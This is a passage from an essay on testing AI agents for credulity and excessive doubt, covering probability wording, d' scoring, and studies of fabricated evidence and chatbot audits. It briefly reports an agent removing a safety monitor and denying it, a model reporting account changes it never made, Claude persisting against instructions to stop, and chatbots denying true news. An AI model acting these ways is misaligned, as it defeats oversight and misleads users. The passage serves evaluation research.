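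Models don't always follow such documents. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. In July, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Claude reported that a new Anthropic model appeared to have failed a safety test. A fictional version of the company's chief executive reviewed the evidence and told Claude to stop. Claude kept raising the problem, helped an employee challenge what looked like a cover-up, and coached her on whistleblowing. Helping a person who may decide to report is less drastic than Claude reporting on its own, but if someone had forged the test results, they could have exploited the same persistence.

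The agent sorting invoices should do nothing that would help conceal the suspected fraud. It can use the access it already has to record when the files appeared and who added them, and to check whether the test records are consistent with the emails. It should then tell the user, or a contact the company has named for this purpose, that it has found material that appears to show falsified tests and that it hasn't established whether the material is authentic. Companies should name that contact before they deploy the agent, and choose someone outside the user's department. If there is no such contact and the user may be involved, the agent can decline to continue and explain why.

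### Writing the finding

Vague words can undo careful analysis. In 1951 American analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office responsible, took this to mean a chance of about 65 percent. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

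American intelligence agencies now attach numbers to such words. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards for analysis, gives the following scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
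| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

An agent should give the probability beside a word such as "likely", because many readers will never see the scale that defines the word. It should base that number on the evidence in its notes rather than on how certain it feels, since the models in Shah and Ozgur's experiment stayed highly confident when they were wrong.

The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, while confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a 50% estimate about a country with no reliable sources. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

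They must also separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, explain what causes the uncertainty, and consider alternatives. A companion directive on sourcing, number 206, requires citations and descriptions of anything that affects a source's quality, such as its access, its motives or possible deception. Where useful, it also requires a summary of the sources' overall strengths and weaknesses.

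For the Iranian video, a finding along these lines could read:

- Seen: a video released by Iran's government shows a missile hitting a building that resembles the school.
- Checked: no copy from before the strike turned up in three image search engines. A satellite image taken two days later shows the same collapsed corner.
- Not checked: the original file, the identity of the person who filmed it, and the type of missile.
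- Judgment: the video very likely (about 82%) shows the strike on the school without alteration. The main alternative, at about 16%, is that someone added the missile to real footage.
- Confidence: moderate. The estimate depends heavily on one satellite image, and the video comes from a government with an interest in the answer.
- What would change it: if the satellite image has the wrong date or place, the probability falls to about 57%. A copy of the clip without the missile would show that someone had altered one of the two versions, and the original file could show which.

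The agent doesn't identify whose missile it was in its finding, because nothing it checked settles that. A researcher can publish the finding without choosing between accusing the United States and staying silent. A reader with better access, such as a weapons specialist, can also use the lines on what the agent didn't check to see where to help.

An agent should state its doubt about a recording in the sentence people are most likely to copy. A headline reading "Video shows American missile hitting school" will reach more people than a careful paragraph beneath it.

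### Correcting a published finding

A correction has to reach everything that relied on the mistake. In May 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency warned that an Iraqi defector who had described mobile biological laboratories was a fabricator, but it didn't withdraw the report based on his claims. The information still appeared in the joint intelligence estimate that October and in Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations the following February. The analysts who used it had the report but had missed the warning.

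An agent that corrects a finding should put the correction at the top of the original and state what was wrong, what is now known and how the probability has changed. It should keep the old version, marked as superseded, so that readers can see what they relied on. It should also alert everyone who received the finding and use the links in its notes to reopen every conclusion that depended on it. If the agent has already acted on the finding, for example by freezing an account, it has to reconsider that action too.

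Readers often keep using information after they learn that it is false. In an experiment published in 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read about a warehouse fire, which early reports linked to paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Participants later read that the closet had been empty. They remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas. They did so less when the correction included another cause, such as evidence of arson. If the agent learns that the missile video shows a different strike, it should identify that strike by date and place if it can, instead of only withdrawing the claim.

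An agent can warn people before it has proof. If new evidence lowers the probability that a video is genuine from 82% to 40%, the agent can't call it fake, but a reader who is about to publish needs the new figure immediately.

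## Testing an agent for credulity and excessive doubt

Developers need to measure both an agent's credulity and its excessive doubt before anyone relies on its findings. Many published tests measure only credulity. An agent that rejects everything gets a perfect score on a test like Schlichtkrull's, where every item is false, so a developer who picks the top scorer may release an agent that dismisses real footage of a war crime. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because an agent that rejects everything is right 90% of the time if 90% of the items are false.

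### Discrimination and bias

Signal detection theory separates two qualities that a single score mixes. Discrimination is how well an agent tells fakes from genuine items, and bias is how readily it rejects items of either kind.

The theory treats the agent as if it gave each item a suspicion score and rejected everything above a threshold. Fakes score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold lets some fakes through and rejects some genuine items. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine items. To make fewer mistakes of both kinds, the agent has to get better at telling fakes from genuine items.

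The usual version assumes that the scores in each group follow a normal, bell-shaped curve with the same spread. Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d prime", and bias, written c, are then:

d' = z(share of fakes rejected) − z(share of genuine items rejected)

c = −½ × (z(share of fakes rejected) + z(share of genuine items rejected))

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is about 1.64 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A d' of 0 means the agent rejects fakes and genuine items at the same rate. A negative c means it leans towards rejection.

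| | Fakes rejected | Genuine items rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 50% | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Agent B | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |

A test with only fakes would rank Agent A first, although Agent B is much better at telling fakes from genuine items. If Agent B reports its suspicion as a score, its developers can lower the threshold for rejecting an item until it catches 95% of fakes, as Agent A does. According to the model, Agent B would then reject 20% of genuine items, compared with 50% for Agent A.

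If the developers can't move the threshold, the better choice depends on the base rate of fakes and the cost of each mistake. Agent A accepts 15 percentage points fewer of the fakes but rejects 45 points more of the genuine items. If q is the share of fakes, Agent A is therefore better when:

0.15 × q × cost of accepting a fake > 0.45 × (1 − q) × cost of rejecting a genuine item

The table applies this to 1,000 items.

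| Share of fakes | Agent A's mistakes | Agent B's mistakes | Agent A is better if accepting a fake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 fakes accepted, 450 genuine items rejected | 20 accepted, 45 rejected | more than 27 times as much as rejecting a genuine item |
| 50% | 25 accepted, 250 rejected | 100 accepted, 25 rejected | more than 3 times as much |
| 90% | 45 accepted, 50 rejected | 180 accepted, 5 rejected | more than a third as much |

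An insurer that receives mostly honest photographs would want Agent B. A company that would lose 100 times as much from acting on a forged payment order as from delaying a genuine one would want Agent A, even if only 10% of the orders were forged.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) used the same formulas in *Correction or Manipulation?* to test whether agents give way more readily to a user who is correcting a real error than to one who is pushing a false answer. Of seven models, only the two versions of GPT-6 were good at telling these users apart. When users cited a source that the agent couldn't look up, five models gave way more readily and four became worse at telling the users apart. Instructing the models to change an answer only on verifiable evidence mostly altered how readily they gave way, and made only one model better at telling the users apart. If the test had counted only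 how often models accepted false answers, the change could have looked like better judgment.

### Documented cases of excessive doubt

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and said that any sensational claims the user was seeing probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT also gave reasons for the user's supposed confusion, such as "sensational headlines".

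*Wired* blamed the age of the models' training data. But when the Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so Columbia Journalism Review concludes that ChatGPT had not searched the first time. Perplexity said that its system had flagged *Wired*'s question as likely fraud, which can lead it to use less computing power on an answer. An agent that accepted either denial would have had a reason to call genuine footage of the raid fake.

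Assistants have also assigned genuine photographs to the wrong war. In July 2025 a journalist in Gaza photographed a malnourished child, and US senator Bernie Sanders shared the pictures after Israel's prime minister said there was no starvation there. AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake* reports that when a user asked Grok what year the pictures were taken, it answered 2016, and others then claimed that they came from Yemen. AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* reports that Grok also attributed a new photograph of a girl in Gaza to Iraq in 2014, apologised after users objected, and then repeated the error.

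People made similar mistakes about the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, recount that some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. Alt News reports that an X user dismissed another photograph of the burial site as a picture of Indonesia during the Covid pandemic.

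Real objects can have features that look like signs of fabrication. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. People accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered words on his blanket were garbled, as they often are on cheap textiles. An agent that treats garbled lettering as proof of generation would also wrongly conclude that he was fake.

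In a similar error recorded by Full Fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after the charity had published its article on the clip. Google objected that the charity had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. Only a few of the 39 major errors in that trial involved denying something true, but Full Fact mostly asks about false claims, so the models had few chances to make that mistake.

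### What general warnings do

A warning to be suspicious can lower an agent's threshold for rejecting evidence without curing its credulity. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading AI-generated article influenced participants' reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a person or to an AI. An advance warning against trusting AI-generated information lowered participants' trust in it generally, but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. A brief disclaimer had no effect either. Debunking the false content afterwards reduced its influence, but only the warning and the debunking together removed it.

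Lower general trust doesn't necessarily make people disbelieve a particular true statement. But Clayton and colleagues found in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020) that a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Labels on specific false headlines didn't lower belief in true ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with online games that teach people to recognise misinformation. The games made players readier to call any news false, but no better at telling true news from false.

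Agents can react the same way. After Kanaan and colleagues' warning, Gemini-3.6-Flash refused more false notices but became slightly worse at telling them from genuine ones. Its d', calculated from their figures, fell from about 1.8 to about 1.4.

### Evidence designed to be hard to refute

More specific warnings might do better. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested one against fabricated evidence that a model can't easily disprove, such as an invented expert statement or an alleged leak. They built the evidence in four steps:

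1. GPT-4.1 read a trustworthy news article and wrote a false claim based on it. Easy claims contradicted known facts, medium ones mixed true and invented details, and hard ones stayed close to the article but changed its conclusion.
2. A copy of the model acting as planner drafted several pieces of supporting evidence.
3. A second copy, the reviewer, looked for conflicts with widely known facts.
4. A third, the refiner, rewrote the evidence to remove those conflicts while keeping the false message. The reviewer and refiner repeated this until the evidence passed or they reached a limit.

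This produced 4,800 false claims in eight subject areas, including health, technology and sport. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible. The researchers then asked seven models (counting one model twice, with and without its reasoning mode) to rate their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table gives average scores for four of the models on the hard claims. The last column shows the scores when the models also saw a warning, written by GPT-4.1, about the intent behind the evidence.

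| Model | No evidence | First drafts | After three rounds of rewriting | Rewritten evidence with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 | 2.99 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 2.71 |

The first drafts barely moved the models and sometimes made them more sceptical, so most of the effect came from the rewriting. Wan and colleagues report that scores rose by an average of 93.0%. That figure is easy to misread because the scale starts at 1. For example, GPT-5's score on the hard claims more than doubled, but the rise covered about half of the scale. A single piece of rewritten evidence raised GPT-5's score by 85.4%.

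Switching on reasoning made Qwen-turbo more vulnerable, raising its belief scores by 23.1%. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give more weight to a coherent account of the material in front of them than to their prior knowledge. Across 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, the evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's, often replacing cautious advice with riskier advice.

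It was reasonable for the models to change their beliefs somewhat. They could not check the evidence, and experts found most of it credible, so people in their place would probably have done the same. But it is worrying that material a language model can produce in minutes moved the models from disbelief to belief.

To produce the warning, an analyst model first read the evidence and described the intent behind it, for example by pointing out selective quotation. Showing this description before the evidence lowered belief scores by 8.4% to 40.9%, but scores on the hard claims stayed above their original level. GPT-4.1 was the most effective analyst, reducing scores by 31.8% on average, probably because it had also written the evidence. Qwen2.5-72B's 11.0% reduction may better indicate how well the warning would work against a forger whose tools are unknown.

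The results don't show that the warning helped the analyst tell true claims from false ones, because every claim was false. To show that models can recognise deceptive intent, the researchers asked GPT-5 whether each piece of evidence supported or opposed its claim, and it identified about 99% as supporting. But genuine evidence also supports its claim, so this test can't distinguish it from deceptive evidence. The researchers would also need to give the same analyst honest evidence for true claims and measure how much the warning lowered its belief in them.

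### Sources with a motive to mislead

Models can give less weight to a source with a motive to deceive when that motive is plain. According to *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues found that models sometimes accounted for sources' incentives about as well as possible in controlled settings, but did so less reliably with realistic material such as online advertising.

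Models may also judge motives too kindly. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), models credited a whistleblower with more duty and concern for others than people did, and with less self-interest and intent to harm. The researchers compared these ratings with signals inside the models. The internal signals for bad motives were also weak, so the models weren't suppressing a harsher view. Their ratings for good motives were higher than the internal signals. People's ratings don't prove the whistleblower's real motives, and the models may have been fairer. But an agent that underestimates self-interest will also underestimate the chance that someone has forged a recording.

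Robinson and colleagues tested for both credulity and excessive doubt. Six models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best deal while avoiding a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model gave them helpful advice in some runs and tried to mislead them in others. Without advice, the six models succeeded about 71% of the time. The researchers tried a warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative, and also a "vigilance harness", a program that asks the model separately what it would do unadvised and how good the advised action looks, then updates its trust in the advisor.

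| | Success with malicious advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

In Robinson and colleagues' averages, helpful advice raised success by about 20 points, but adding the harness removed 17 of them. This suggests that the harness loses most of the benefit of good advice, although they present it as keeping most of it. It protected the models largely by reducing the advisor's influence. With only 24 tasks, the exact figures are uncertain.

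The models could tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions that malicious advice recommended −0.47 on average, and those that helpful advice recommended 0.54. They apparently failed to make that judgment, or to use it, while working on the task.

### NewsGuard's repeated tests

NewsGuard has regularly tested leading chatbots on false claims circulating in the news, typically ten per audit. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* describes three kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes it is true, and a malicious prompt tries to get around the model's safeguards.

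NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated a false claim in response to 18% of questions in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share in which they debunked the claim rose from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard links the rise in false answers to the fall in refusals, because chatbots that had begun to search the web stopped declining questions and sometimes relied on poor sources. Among only the questions that chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near doubling in the title.

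Results also vary widely from one audit to the next. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a failure rate of 40% for June 2025 and 25% for July, counting both false answers and refusals. Each audit tests only ten claims, so a single claim that deceives every chatbot adds ten percentage points to the failure rate. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard ran the audit again in May 2026, but its public summary doesn't give a rate.

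More recent figures come from a joint test with NPR, using data collected in July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time. The researchers asked two questions about each of 15 stories, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened correctly, analysed the claim or its sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on one story because it presented the false report as real and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that the questions were rare in normal use and that many failed answers gave helpful context and links.

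NPR also found that chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. This helps people choose between the tools, but every story was false, as in NewsGuard's own audits, so the tests can't distinguish a chatbot that weighs evidence well from one that rejects all surprising news. NewsGuard's audits also included malicious prompts, which complicate the results because a model that writes propaganda on request may still be able to identify it as false.

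### Designing a sound test

A sound test pairs each false item with a genuine one about a similar event, from a similar kind of source and of similar technical quality. Otherwise an agent can score well with a shortcut, such as rejecting everything blurry. Some genuine items should look suspicious, like Ismail's blanket, and some false ones should look flawless. Without genuine items, Chen and colleagues would have missed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rejection of real software. Testers should also vary the share of false items, so that an agent can't do well by assuming that half of them are false.

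The events must be ones that the model can't remember from training, such as those in today's news. *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes 2,100 multiple-choice questions that researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI drew from same-day BBC reports in February 2026. The best of six chatbots answered 95.6% correctly. When the researchers changed one detail in some questions to make the premise false, accuracy fell to 70.0% for Grok 4 and 19.0% for GPT-5.

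Noticing the false detail and answering correctly were different abilities. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered 55% of those questions correctly, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly. The two figures rank the models in opposite order, so a tester who used one to predict the other would get the ranking wrong.

Invented events, like those in Shah and Ozgur's experiment, also prevent an agent from answering from memory, provided the true items are as unfamiliar as the false ones. When a test uses real news, fact-checks soon appear online and change the answers, as Full Fact found, so testers should save the search results and give every agent the same ones.

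People should attempt the test with the same tools as the agent, as they did in that experiment. If careful people can't separate the true items from the false ones, an agent's failure to do so is weak evidence of poor judgment. A tester can group such items separately and count "the evidence doesn't settle the question" as the right response.

Testers should score an agent separately on text, photographs, audio and video, and on each generator, because an average can hide large differences. The volunteers in Shykula and colleagues' video experiment had a d' of about 1.4 on clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 0.04 on those from LTX 2.3.

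The test should also score the agent's stated confidence. The Brier score does this by squaring the difference between the agent's probability that a video is genuine and the correct answer, which is 1 if the video is genuine and 0 if it is fake. Lower scores are better. An agent that says a video is 90% likely to be genuine scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is genuine and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is fake.

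Suppose the agent says 90% for each of ten videos, and seven are genuine. Its average score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, which is what it would have got by saying 50% every time. If it had said 70%, its score would have been 0.21. In general, if a share q of such videos is genuine and the agent says p, its average score is:

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

This is lowest when p equals q, so an agent can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence or hiding it.

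To check calibration, the tester groups the agent's claims by stated confidence and checks what share of each group is true. About 70% of the claims that it called 70% likely should be true. The report also needs d' or a similar measure of discrimination, because an agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell genuine items from synthetic ones. If half of the items are genuine, an agent that says 50% about all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its answers are useless for telling which ones are genuine.

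Finally, testers have to observe what the agent does. In a second study, Basta and colleagues had the models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven models never broke the rule under pressure, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers in the first study. Ministral 8B reported changes it hadn't made. A tester should therefore read the log of tool calls instead of relying on what the agent reports. The test should also include verified users whose requests the agent ought to carry out.

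A small test can leave the ranking of two agents in doubt. If Agent B rejects 5 of 100 genuine items, its true rejection rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, and that uncertainty alone would put its d' between about 2.1 and 2.9. If it rejects 50 of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 7%. Ten clips of the same explosion don't count as ten separate items, because an agent that misjudges one will probably misjudge the others.
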